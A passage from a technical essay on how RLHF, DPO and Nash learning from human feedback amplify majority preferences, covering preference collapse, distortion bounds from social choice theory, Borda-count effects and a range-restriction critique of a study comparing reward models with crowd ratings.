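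−p ln σ(Δ) − (1 − p) ln σ(−Δ)

The slope of this loss is σ(Δ) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(Δ) = p. The fitted difference is therefore Δ = ln(p/(1 − p)). The exact solution of the KL-penalised objective then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(Δ/β). The exponential cancels the logarithm, which leaves

odds of A = reference odds of A × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If 60% of people prefer A, p/(1 − p) is 1.5. The table starts from a reference policy that gives both answers equally often. The last three columns show how likely different people are to get the answer they prefer.

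| β | Odds of A against B | Someone who prefers A | Someone who prefers B | A random person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 69.2% | 30.8% | 53.8% |
| 0.1 | 57.7 | 98.3% | 1.7% | 59.7% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.97% | 0.03% | 60.0% |

With β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time, which matches the split in opinion. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98.3% of the time.

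Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved the same result in a slightly different form, with the optimised probability of an answer proportional to its reference probability times p^(1/β). The result also holds for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has the same ideal solution. They put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so training raises the split in opinion to between the 10th and the 100th power. If 80% of people prefer A and β is 0.1, the policy gives A 99.9999% of the time.

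The result extends to more than two answers if people's rankings fit a generalised version of the Bradley–Terry model. In that case, p is the share of people who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a question about the best way to reduce income inequality, with 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people favouring four different policies. If the reference model is equally likely to recommend each policy and β = 0.1, the trained model would recommend the most popular one more than 99.99% of the time.

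This requires very little drift. Going from an even mix to 98.3% A takes 0.61 nats, whereas OpenAI's final policies for Reddit summaries had drifted 14 and 18 nats. Best-of-n has the same effect without any β. With six draws from an even reference, it returns B only if all six are B, which happens 1.6% of the time. It also depends only on which score is higher, so a 51–49 split in opinion gives the same result as a 99–1 split.

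### Correct optimisation or a failure

Compared with matching the split, setting β = 0.1 raises the chance of getting the preferred answer by 38 points for six people out of ten and lowers it by 38 points for the other four. Because the first group is larger, the average chance rises by nearly 8 points.

Someone who cares about that average can reasonably call this a success. A policy that doesn't know who is asking can satisfy at most 60% of people, which it does by always choosing A. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) describe the loss of variety as the result of training correctly reaching the optimum that its objective specifies. On this view, anyone who dislikes the outcome should change the objective rather than blame the algorithm.

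Raters can also disagree because some of them make mistakes. Slocum and colleagues concede that some overweighting of the majority may help then, because it works like a majority vote. Raters disagreed 37% of the time in one of the datasets the paper used, and much of that disagreement may be random. If 60% of raters pick the correct answer to a factual question and 40% misread it, a policy that copied the split would be wrong 40% of the time without benefiting anyone.

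*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that exponential reweighting never lowers the expected value of a system's answers when the reward is accurate and the system's purpose is fixed. It also proves that when the purpose varies, strong enough optimisation does worse than an idealised system that keeps its full range of answers and chooses one after learning the purpose. In the 60–40 case, a system that knew each user's preference could satisfy everyone.

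Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a policy that always gives one answer may misrepresent the people who judged it. They propose that an answer's probability should be at least some fixed positive fraction of the share of people who rank it first. RLHF without a KL penalty fails this test however small the fraction. Drawing a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer matches these shares exactly, so in the example it gives A 60% of the time. But on average only 52% of people then get the answer they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone gets A.

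The same collapse occurs without a reward model. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) works directly from the share of people who prefer one answer to another, and seeks a policy that no other policy beats on average. Kim and colleagues show that with two answers, this policy always gives the one the majority prefers. The collapse therefore comes from optimising for majority approval.

Kim and colleagues also object that tiny changes in opinion can reverse the outcome. Without a KL penalty, the policy switches from always giving B to always giving A when support for A rises from just under half to just over half. The penalty smooths the switch, but near an even split each percentage point of opinion still moves the policy by about 1/β points. When support for A goes from 49% to 51%, A's share of the answers goes from 40% to 60% with β = 0.1, and from 2% to 98% with β = 0.01. Even 1,000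 independent comparisons would leave a standard error of 1.6 points in the estimate of support, so on a closely divided question, chance differences in who took part could decide which answer the policy favours.

The effect of strong optimisation depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time. If the four people out of ten who prefer the less popular answer are drawn at random for each question, then over many questions everyone gets their preferred answer about 60% of the time with β = 0.1 and 52% of the time with β = 1, so everyone is better off under strong optimisation. If the same four people are always in the minority, they get their preferred answer less than 2% of the time with β = 0.1. This second case is a realistic worry because political and religious disagreements often divide people along the same lines on many questions. Both calculations ignore how strongly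 each person feels.

### When the reference policy has already chosen

So far the reference policy has been neutral between the answers, but real language models rarely are. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the reference policy's bias carries over into the optimised policy even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, training practically disregards minority preferences.

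With β = 1, the optimised policy's odds of giving A are the reference policy's odds times the odds that a person prefers A. If 60% of people prefer A but the reference policy gives it only 1% of the time, the optimised policy gives it 1.5% of the time, which underrepresents the majority.

A smaller β reduces the reference policy's influence, but it also amplifies the majority preference. In this example, β = 0.081 would raise A's probability to 60%. On another question with the same split in opinion but an even reference, the same β would raise it to 99.3%. No single setting matches opinion on both questions. Xiao and colleagues report that with β = 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of people prefer ends up with over 99% of the probability. By the formula above, 61.3% support is enough to reach 99% if the reference is even.

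They also proved that replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family (the f-divergences) doesn't remove the bias. Stopping training early reduces it, but training still moves the policy toward a biased target. They propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards variety.

### Small errors between equally good answers

Some answers are equally good, such as two correct proofs of the same theorem. An accurate reward model gives them equal scores, so optimisation doesn't change their relative frequency, because it multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0/β), which is 1 for every β. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this is a drawback when the reward is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, because a correct solution that the reference policy gives 99 times less often than another correct one stays 99 times rarer, however weak the penalty.

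Real reward models seldom give two different texts exactly the same score. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark that rewrites inputs without changing their meaning, treats similar scores for the original and rewritten versions as ideal, but similar scores may not be close enough. Suppose people are evenly split between A and B, and the reward model scores A 0.2 points higher. In Bradley–Terry terms, it predicts that 55% of people prefer A, an error that would be easy to miss. But with β = 0.05, optimisation multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.2/0.05), or about 55, which turns an even mix of A and B into 98.2% A. GX-Chen and colleagues mention penalties as low as 0.001, which would greatly amplify even smaller errors.

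If people don't mind which answer they get, this only reduces variety. But a single score can't distinguish indifference from an even split, where half of people firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. In an even split, the same 0.2-point error cuts the chance that B's supporters get their preferred answer from 50% to 1.8%. The chance for a random person is still exactly 50%, because A's supporters gain as much as B's supporters lose. The two gaps combine here, because a small estimation error determines which half of the population loses, and a check of average approval can't reveal the loss, however many people take part.

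Slocum and colleagues use synonyms as an example of variety worth keeping. They suggest that an optimised policy would choose one of two nearly interchangeable words almost every time, but this depends on β. A 51–49 preference gives the preferred word a 98% share with β = 0.01, but only a 60% share with β = 0.1. They connect the idea to Kobak and colleagues' finding that words ChatGPT favours became far more frequent in academic papers after its release. This fits the theory, although other stages of training could also skew a model's word choice.

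Raters' own habits can also produce such score differences. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that annotators systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that this holds even between responses matched for correctness. A reward model that learns this habit predicts its raters' preferences accurately, so more data of the same kind won't remove it. If familiarity adds 0.1 points whenever an answer's reference probability rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), then optimisation with β = 0.1 squares the reference odds. An answer that was four times as common as an equally correct alternative becomes 16 times as common.

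### Measurements in real models

Xiao and colleagues looked for preference collapse in two open models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, which they trained on a public dataset of human preferences. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared their relative probabilities. The reference policy usually put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were more even.

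They suspect differences in length are partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so 20 extra tokens with a probability of 50% each make a response about a million times less likely. This weakens the link between a response's low probability and minority opinions, because people can word the same view in countless ways, and a policy may express it often even though any one long wording is extremely rare.

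The researchers calculated the KL divergence between the trained policy's relative probabilities for each pair and the reward model's. With standard RLHF and β = 1, the average was 2.23 nats for Llama and 1.17 for OPT. A policy that always gave an answer with only an 11% chance of winning, according to the reward model, would have a divergence of about 2.2 nats. For smaller values of β, they divided the reward by β before the comparison, so these tests measure the reference policy's influence but not the amplification of the majority. All the tests compared policies with a reward model's preferences and used no new human judgments.

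Slocum and colleagues measured variety more directly. They trained versions of Mistral-7B with ordinary DPO and with a variant that controls variety separately. In two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, the DPO model kept using the same doctor's name and family relationship. In another test, each model responded 32 times to each of 60 political statements, and GPT-4o-mini rated how far each response agreed. The DPO model's stances varied less than the variant's. On two multiple-choice tests, the model's confidence also predicted its accuracy less well after DPO than before preference training.

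These results are consistent with the direction the proposition predicts, but they don't test its numbers. Testing those would require knowing what share of people prefer each answer, then checking how often the trained policy gives it.

The same study shows that concentration has benefits as well as costs. It describes a hypothetical geometry problem on which 60% of the preferred solutions avoid coordinates and 40% use them, but only coordinates work. A policy that kept the 60–40 mix would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. For a policy trained with β = 0.1 and an evenly split reference, the chance is 16%. In the study's experiments on hard grade-school maths problems, the DPO model found a correct answer within 128 attempts 49% of the time, compared with 58% for a more varied version. On medium-difficulty problems, the DPO model was ahead by 85% to 81%, and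 it also did better when it had only one attempt.

Skobelev and colleagues used three large opinion surveys to compare how often two answers to the same question match for chatbots and for people. For three of the four chatbots they tested, the typical match rate was 1.6 to 2.9 times as high as for two survey respondents. The 60–40 example would fall in this range. Two random people agree 52% of the time, while two answers from a policy that gives A 98.3% of the time match 96.6% of the time, or 1.9 times as often. But the surveys can't show which stage of training made the chatbots so uniform. On programming tasks, the four models ranged from more varied than human programmers to less varied.

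Evidence is mixed on how much preference training itself reduces variety. Skobelev and colleagues cite a study by Kirk and colleagues in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed three versions of the open model Olmo 3 through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Variety fell most sharply during supervised fine-tuning when the examples came from only two teacher models, and during DPO when they came from a broader range of sources. On some tasks, nearly all of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, while on others most of it consisted of correct ones.

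## When the majority's choice is worse on average

Counting how many people get the answer they prefer treats every preference as equally strong. If four people out of ten prefer B and care much more than the six who prefer A, giving everyone A can leave people worse off on average than giving everyone B. A reward model trained on comparisons can fail to reflect this, because each comparison records which answer someone chose but not how much the choice mattered to them.

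### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose each answer has a utility, or value, between 0 and 1 for each person. Sixty per cent of people value A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, while the other forty per cent value A at 0 and B at 0.9. Most people prefer A, but B has the higher average utility, at 0.54 compared with 0.36 for A.

Now suppose each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model. Someone who values A at u and B at v chooses A with probability σ(β(u − v)), where β measures how reliably people pick the answer they value more. (This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in training.) With β = 10, the choices are as follows.

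| Share of people | A's value minus B's | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.3 | 95.3% |
| 40% | −0.9 | 0.01% |
| Everyone | −0.18 | 57.2% |

A wins 57% of comparisons even though it is worth less on average than B. An accurate reward model would score A 0.29 points above B. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy would produce A about 95% of the time.

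This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. The majority's lead of 0.3 raises their chance of choosing A by 45 points, from 50% to 95%. The minority's preference is three times as strong but lowers their chance by only 50 points, because a probability can't go below zero. Per unit of value, the mild preference counts 2.7 times as much as the strong one.

If people chose less reliably, B would win. With β = 1, the majority choose A only 57% of the time and the minority choose B 71% of the time, so A wins 46% of comparisons overall. A wins more than half only when β is above about 5.2. Inconsistent choices are useful here because people choose less consistently when they care less, so the choices carry information about how strongly people prefer an answer. If people were perfectly consistent, their choices would show only which answer they prefer.

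Whether this is an estimation gap depends on what "average human judgment" means. The reward model predicts people's votes perfectly, and new raters would also prefer A in 57% of comparisons. But the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order by average value, and more data of the same kind won't correct the ranking.

### What the votes leave out

With β = 10, very different populations can produce the same win rate.

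| Population | A's average value | B's average value | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% mildly prefer A, 40% strongly prefer B | 0.36 | 0.54 | 57% |
| Everyone values A at 0.60 and B at 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 57% |
| 55% value A at 1 and B at 0; 45% value A at 0 and B at 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.135 | 57% |

A method that uses only win rates has to make the same choice for all three populations. The first population loses a third of the value it could have had if the method chooses A, while the third loses three quarters if it chooses B. A is therefore the safer choice, even though B is better for the first population.

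Asking the same person twice only partly helps to tell these populations apart. Two labels from one person would agree 95% of the time in the first population and 51% in the second, so those two are easy to distinguish. But the labels would agree 96% of the time in the third population, which makes it hard to distinguish from the first.

A more direct remedy is to ask people how much they care. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone would choose an answer without an obvious spelling error over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice, so the Bradley–Terry model scores the two improvements alike. Whitfill and Slocum had five raters say how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, and collected more than 25,000 such judgments. The raters reported that these took roughly 6–10% longer per item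 than ordinary comparisons.

A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56% less squared error than one trained on comparisons alone. Some advantage was to be expected, since only the first model had seen any amounts. The payments were also hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum wanted to help a single developer decide which prompts matter most, not to weigh one person's interests against another's. They divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which removes any difference in how much people care overall.

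### Distortion and its limits

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average value a training method can lose in this way. They borrowed the idea of distortion from research on voting:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility obtained

In the example, always giving A has a distortion of 0.54/0.36, or 1.5. A method's overall distortion is its worst ratio over all possible populations, given unlimited comparisons. Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person supplies only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

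(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is close to β/2 when β is large.

The proof uses a population in which every answer beats every other exactly half the time. With β = 10, this happens when 4.8% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 95.2% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.01. The comparisons don't show which answer is special, so with many answers to choose from, a guess will nearly always miss it. The special answer is worth 0.048 on average and the others about 0.0095, a fifth as much. The ratio is large, but the loss is only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, much less than the 0.18 lost by choosing A over B.

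Nash learning from human feedback seeks a policy that no rival beats on average, and it achieves the best possible guarantee. It treats training as a game between two players, who each submit a policy. A random person compares one answer from each policy, and the player whose answer wins scores a point. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the resulting policy mixes the three. In the 60–40 example, the resulting policy always gives A, which is the same mistake that standard training makes.

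The guarantee comes from an inequality that holds for all values u and v between 0 and 1:

σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ β(Lu − ℓv)

Here L is the slope of the logistic curve at zero, which is ¼, and ℓ is the curve's average slope between zero and β. Since no other policy beats the Nash policy, it wins at least half its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility. If u is the value of the Nash policy's answer and v the value of the best policy's, the left side averaged over people and answers is therefore at least zero. So L times the Nash policy's average utility is at least ℓ times the best policy's, and the distortion is at most L/ℓ, which equals the limit above.

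Gölz and colleagues proved that the distortion of standard training with no limit on KL divergence is at most the square of this figure. They also showed that this distortion can reach about β when β is large, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning's guarantee | Upper bound for standard training, no KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
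| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.0 | 25 |

Gölz and colleagues consider β = 4.6 plausible and call 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee, though people could still get less than half of the value they could have had. Researchers in the older voting literature assume that people never choose the answer they value less. Under that assumption, standard training's voting rule has no finite bound. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) gives bounds for a range of voting rules when people's rankings are partly random.

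### Pooled rewards as a Borda count

That voting rule is the Borda count, which ranks answers by their average win rate. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof that an ideal reward model follows this rule. When the Bradley–Terry loss is at its minimum, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it could be compared with, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so scores and average win rates produce the same ranking.

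The Borda count doesn't always favour the majority's choice. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), three people out of five rank blue above red above green, and two rank red above green above blue. Blue beats both other colours by three votes to two, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6 because nobody ranks it last. Nash learning would choose blue, since *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that Nash learning converges to the majority winner when majority preferences contain no cycles. Red could easily be worth more on average, so choosing it isn't necessarily a mistake.

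*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the compromise option is worse on average. A third of users love long summaries (4 points, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third love short ones (the same scores in reverse), and a third slightly prefer medium ones (1 point, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, and medium ones average only 1. Yet medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so they get the highest reward. The margin is tiny, but strong optimisation can amplify it, just as it can amplify a narrow majority.

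An answer's Borda count also depends on which other answers it is compared with and how often. Shirali and colleagues give another example with two equally common types of user and three answers, worth 4.5, 5 and 4 points on average. When the third answer makes up 2% of the answers in the comparison data, the second correctly gets the highest reward. When it makes up 4%, the first gets the highest reward, even though the users and the answers are the same. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change this result. Halpern and colleagues describe a practical version, in which a language model words one answer in many slightly different ways and so increases its share of the comparisons.

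### Why a KL limit can make it worse

Gölz and colleagues used an example with three answers to prove that a limit on KL divergence can make standard training's distortion grow exponentially with β. For illustration, suppose β = 10 and nearly everyone values answer a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but one person in a thousand values b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The average value is then about 0.1 for a and 0.001 for b.

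In direct comparisons, a beats b 73% of the time. Both almost always lose to c, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.10% of the time, against 0.06%) because b's few supporters always choose it. If c appears 2,000 times as often as either of the others in the comparison data, nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c. One score per answer can't match all three win rates, so the reward model fits the common pairs and gets the rare one wrong by scoring b above a.

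Without a KL limit this would do no harm, because the policy would give c. But suppose the reference policy splits its answers evenly between a and b and almost never gives c. A limit of 0.69 nats lets the policy switch entirely to a or entirely to b, but allows only a small increase in how often it gives c. Standard training then moves the policy to b, which is worth about a hundredth as much as a. Nash learning would move it to a, because it uses the direct comparison between a and b, the two answers the policy can switch to.

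The result is even worse if the two answers in each pair aren't drawn independently, for instance when some answers are mostly compared with particular others. Standard training then has no finite bound for any β. Gölz and colleagues note that this could affect Chatbot Arena, which fits the same kind of model and shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

In 2026, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argued in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that the exponential loss comes from a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, not from standard training as such. Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. They studied a version of RLHF that cuts off extreme rewards before optimisation. In a typical case, its distortion grows roughly as β times B, where B is a bound on the natural logarithm of the ratio between any answer's frequencies in the two sources. If no answer is more than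 ten times as common in one source as in the other, B is 2.3. When the two sources match, the distortion is proportional to β, as it is for Nash learning. In the paper's lay summary, they describe the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

This suggests that a developer who collects comparisons of the reference policy's own answers can avoid the three-answer case. A developer who uses a public reward model, as the Rufus-Air recipe does, probably has a larger mismatch, because that model may well have been trained on comparisons of other language models' answers.

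### How large the loss is in practice

These bounds describe worst cases, and the few available measurements suggest smaller losses. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of user, who liked long, short and medium-length chatbot responses, then trained a reward model on their anonymous comparisons. The model correctly ordered 89.6% of test pairs by their true average value. Training only on comparisons where all three types agreed raised this to 93.9%, so pooling all the labels lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

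Shirali and colleagues also used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center opinion surveys to test how often showing some options more than others could change the Borda ranking. It could do so for 306 questions (20%), and for 136 it could change the winner. In one question, 5,101 Americans were asked how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count put the third of four options first, whereas the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. They inferred these rewards from how many people in each political group chose each option, so the surveys show that the rankings are fragile but don't measure lost value.

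Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured value directly, using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person, with the higher-rated coffee always winning, and applied Nash learning within 0.5 nats of a policy that served all four equally. On held-out ratings, the resulting policy had a distortion of 1.005, meaning that the average person lost about half a per cent compared with the best single mix of coffees. The theory gave no guarantee in this case, because choices followed the ratings without error, which made β infinite.

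Some groups lost much more. Brodkey and colleagues compared the policy with the best mix for each of six overlapping groups. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.28, compared with 1.12 when all four coffees were served equally. Allowing more drift improved the result for the population as a whole but worsened it for women, people aged 45 or over and people who knew less about coffee. The researchers picked these groups partly because their tastes differed from the average, so randomly chosen groups would probably have lost less.

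The ratios depend on where the scale starts. Brodkey and colleagues gave the lowest rating a value of zero. In the 60–40 example, adding one point to every value would reduce the distortion from 1.5 to 1.13 without changing anyone's choices. B's average lead of 0.18 would stay the same, so the order of the answers is more trustworthy than the ratio.

A harder problem is that any such average treats one person's 0.9 as three times another person's 0.3. The theory also gives everyone the same β, so a careful rater who chooses consistently seems to care more than a careless one. Someone who rejects such comparisons between people could reasonably prefer to count votes equally, and would then see nothing wrong with choosing A.

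Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge that choosing among four coffees is much simpler than judging a language model's answers. They also ran a test with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", but a language model playing different personas supplied the ratings. Neither test included standard training with a reward model, which has weaker guarantees than Nash learning.

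## Open-ended questions rated by 25 people each

Most preference datasets have only a few labels for each answer, too few to show how widely opinions vary. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 independent judgments of every answer to a set of open-ended questions. They tested how well reward models and other automatic scores matched the average rating, and concluded that the match gets worse when answers are about equally good and when raters disagree about them. Much of the evidence for this conclusion has a simpler statistical explanation.

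The questions came from real users' conversations with chatbots. One user wanted a two-sentence advert for mobile car cleaning, and another asked what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. For each of 50 such prompts, Jiang and colleagues gathered responses from many language models, sorted them into 15 clusters and took one from each for variety. Twenty-five people rated each response from 1 to 5, which gave 18,750 ratings. The researchers also made ten pairs of responses per prompt and asked 25 people which response in each pair was better, which gave another 12,500 judgments. In these comparisons, raters could choose a middle option if the two responses were similar or hard to tell apart.

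2,296 people took part through the crowdwork site Prolific. All spoke English as their first language, and about 85% came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. The data can show that a response divided people, but with only about 14 judgments per person on average, they can hardly show whether the same people are in the minority each time. How much harm strong optimisation does depends largely on whether they are.

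### How well the scores matched the average

Jiang and colleagues tested three kinds of automatic score. Six came from reward models that ranked highly on a standard benchmark. Four came from model judges, which were really two models (OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model Prometheus), each with two sets of instructions. The rest came from 56 ordinary language models, using perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text:

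perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens) )

where N is the number of tokens in the response. Lower perplexity counted as a better score.

Across all 750 responses, the average correlation with the human ratings was 0.36 for the language models, 0.33 for the reward models and 0.31 for the judges. (The paper labels these Pearson correlations in its text but Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, in its tables.) So the reward models, which are built to predict human preferences, did no better than a measure of how predictable the text was. Perhaps raters dislike clumsy or broken text, to which language models also assign low probability. Individual reward models ranged from 0.08 to 0.46, and the best was the smallest, with 8 billion parameters.

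Pooling responses to different prompts slightly disadvantages reward models, whose scores are only comparable within a prompt. The paired judgments avoid this problem because both responses answer the same prompt. But the reward models did worse there, with an average correlation of 0.20, while the language models ranged from 0.31 to 0.46, so pooling doesn't explain the weak results.

### Similar responses and the shrinking range

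Jiang and colleagues worried about cases where several answers are about equally good. If a reward model gives these answers clearly different scores, strong optimisation will favour one of them for no good reason. They expected reward models to do poorly in such cases because the models' training data mostly contains pairs with a clear winner.

To test this, they removed responses whose average rating was unusually high or low and recalculated the correlations. The strictest version kept 598 of the 750 responses, and the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.21. In an appendix, they repeated the test with other ways of choosing the most similar responses, some within each prompt and others across the whole pool. The table gives the range of results when each method kept the most similar 40%.

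| Type of score | All responses | Similar within each prompt | Similar across the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.36 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Model judges | 0.31 | 0.21 to 0.24 | 0.09 to 0.12 |

The two right-hand columns are very different, although Jiang and colleagues describe the findings as consistent across methods. When they chose similar responses within each prompt, the reward models' correlation barely fell, and the language models' correlations mostly stayed level or rose. The large falls appear only for responses chosen from the whole pool.

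Range restriction would produce this pattern, because a correlation depends on how much the human ratings vary as well as on how accurate the scores are. Suppose a reward model's scores have a correlation of 0.50 with human averages. The human averages then account for 25% of the variance in the scores, and error accounts for the other 75%. If we keep only responses whose human averages are spread half as widely, the variance from human averages falls by a factor of four, from 25 units to 6.25, while the error variance stays at 75. The human averages now account for 6.25/81.25, or 7.7%, of the variance. The correlation is the square root of that, about 0.28, even though the reward model is as accurate as before.

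In general, if the spread of human averages shrinks to a fraction k of its original size, a correlation of r becomes

kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

We can estimate how much of the reported fall this accounts for. If the human averages are normally distributed, the most similar 80%, 60% and 40% of responses have 66%, 46% and 30% of the original spread. The next table compares the correlations the formula predicts from these spreads with those Jiang and colleagues reported for the tightest group of each size in the whole pool.

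| Share of responses kept | Reward models: predicted, reported | Judges: predicted, reported | Language models: predicted, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.23, 0.18 | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16, 0.18 | 0.15, 0.14 | 0.18, 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.12 | 0.11, 0.15 |

The prediction assumes that every score is as accurate on similar responses as on the rest, and it comes close to most of the reported figures. The reward models and judges did somewhat worse than predicted when 80% of responses remained, but not when 40% remained, which is where any special weakness with similar responses should be clearest. The calculation is rough because real averages on a five-point scale aren't exactly normally distributed and the formula is for Pearson correlations. Still, the close match suggests that a special weakness explains little of the results.

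Jiang and colleagues ranked the pairs of responses by how many people called the two similar. On the most similar 60% of pairs, the reward models' average correlation fell from 0.20 to 0.09. The same calculation predicts 0.09 from range restriction alone.

Choosing within each prompt leaves the correlation high because some prompts get better responses than others, so the whole pool keeps much of its spread. Much of the remaining correlation could come from these differences between prompts, so it doesn't show that reward models are good at telling similar answers apart.

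Jiang and colleagues did not correct for range restriction. According to the checklist, the paper includes significance tests for the differences between the full set and the subsets, but the appendix gives only the correlations.

A more basic problem with using correlation here is that even an ideal reward model should show a low correlation with average ratings when the responses are equally good. The average ratings of such responses would differ only by chance. With 25 raters whose scores have a standard deviation of 1, chance alone gives the averages a standard deviation of 0.2. A perfect reward model would give all these responses the same score, so it couldn't predict which one happened to get a higher average.

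A better test would use the size of the difference in reward between the two answers in each pair. With one scale factor fitted for each reward model, the Bradley–Terry formula converts this difference into a predicted split among raters, which can be compared with the actual split in the 25 judgments. If reward models exaggerate the differences between equally good answers, they will predict clear winners for pairs on which people are evenly split. The existing 500 pairs could give at least a rough answer.

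For the single ratings, one could fit a line that predicts each reward model's score from the human average, then check whether scores fall further from the line among similar responses. Unlike a correlation, this error doesn't change just because the human averages cover a narrower range.

### Responses that divide raters

Jiang and colleagues also expected the scores to do worse on contested responses, meaning those that raters disagree about. They measured disagreement in six ways, and for each measure they calculated correlations on the 120, 90, 60 and 30 most contested of the 750 responses. The table gives the range of correlations across the six measures for the groups of 120 and 30.

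| Type of score | All responses | 120 most contested | 30 most contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.29 | −0.16 to 0.27 |
| Reward models | 0.33 | 0.23 to 0.36 | −0.07 to 0.38 |
| Model judges | 0.31 | 0.25 to 0.34 | 0.07 to 0.32 |

The correlation clearly fell for language models. For reward models and judges, the 120 most contested responses gave much the same results as the full set. The reward models' correlations were lower in most of the smaller groups, but these estimates are very uncertain. With only 30 responses, the measured correlation can often be anywhere between −0.36 and 0.36 when the true correlation is zero. Averaging six reward models doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because all six scored the same 30 responses.

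The result also depends heavily on how disagreement is measured. When Jiang and colleagues ranked responses by the share of raters who did not give the most common rating, the reward models' correlation on the 30 most contested responses was 0.38, higher than on the full set. When they ranked responses by entropy, which is highest when all the ratings are equally common, the correlation on the top 30 was −0.07.

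Range restriction affects this test too. A response that divides its raters can't average 4.8 out of 5. Entropy is highest when the 25 ratings are spread evenly over the five possible scores, which gives an average of exactly 3. Choosing the most contested responses therefore tends to select averages near the middle of the scale. These averages are also less precise because the ratings vary more. A fairer test would compare contested responses with uncontested ones that have similar averages, and allow for the extra noise.

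For pairs, range restriction is built into the definition of disagreement. Jiang and colleagues calculated it as

1 − ( max(a, b) + ½t ) / n

where a and b are the numbers of people who prefer each response, t is the number who choose the middle option, and n is the total. Since a, b and t add up to n, this equals ½ − |a − b|/2n. The most "contested" pairs are therefore simply those with the closest votes. A pair that splits people evenly scores 0.5, the maximum, but so does a pair that all 25 people call similar. Counting the middle choices would have told the two apart.

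When asked only for overall quality, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.24 with people's preferences on all 500 pairs but only 0.03 on the 325 with the closest votes. If the vote margins were normally distributed, range restriction alone would lower the correlation to about 0.12. On the 325 pairs that most people called similar, the correlation was still 0.20. GPT-4o may therefore have particular trouble with pairs on which people disagree, although the 0.09 difference between the predicted and actual correlations could also be chance.

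Entropy has another weakness as a measure of disagreement, because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an "opposition index" for finding items on which raters form two opposing camps:

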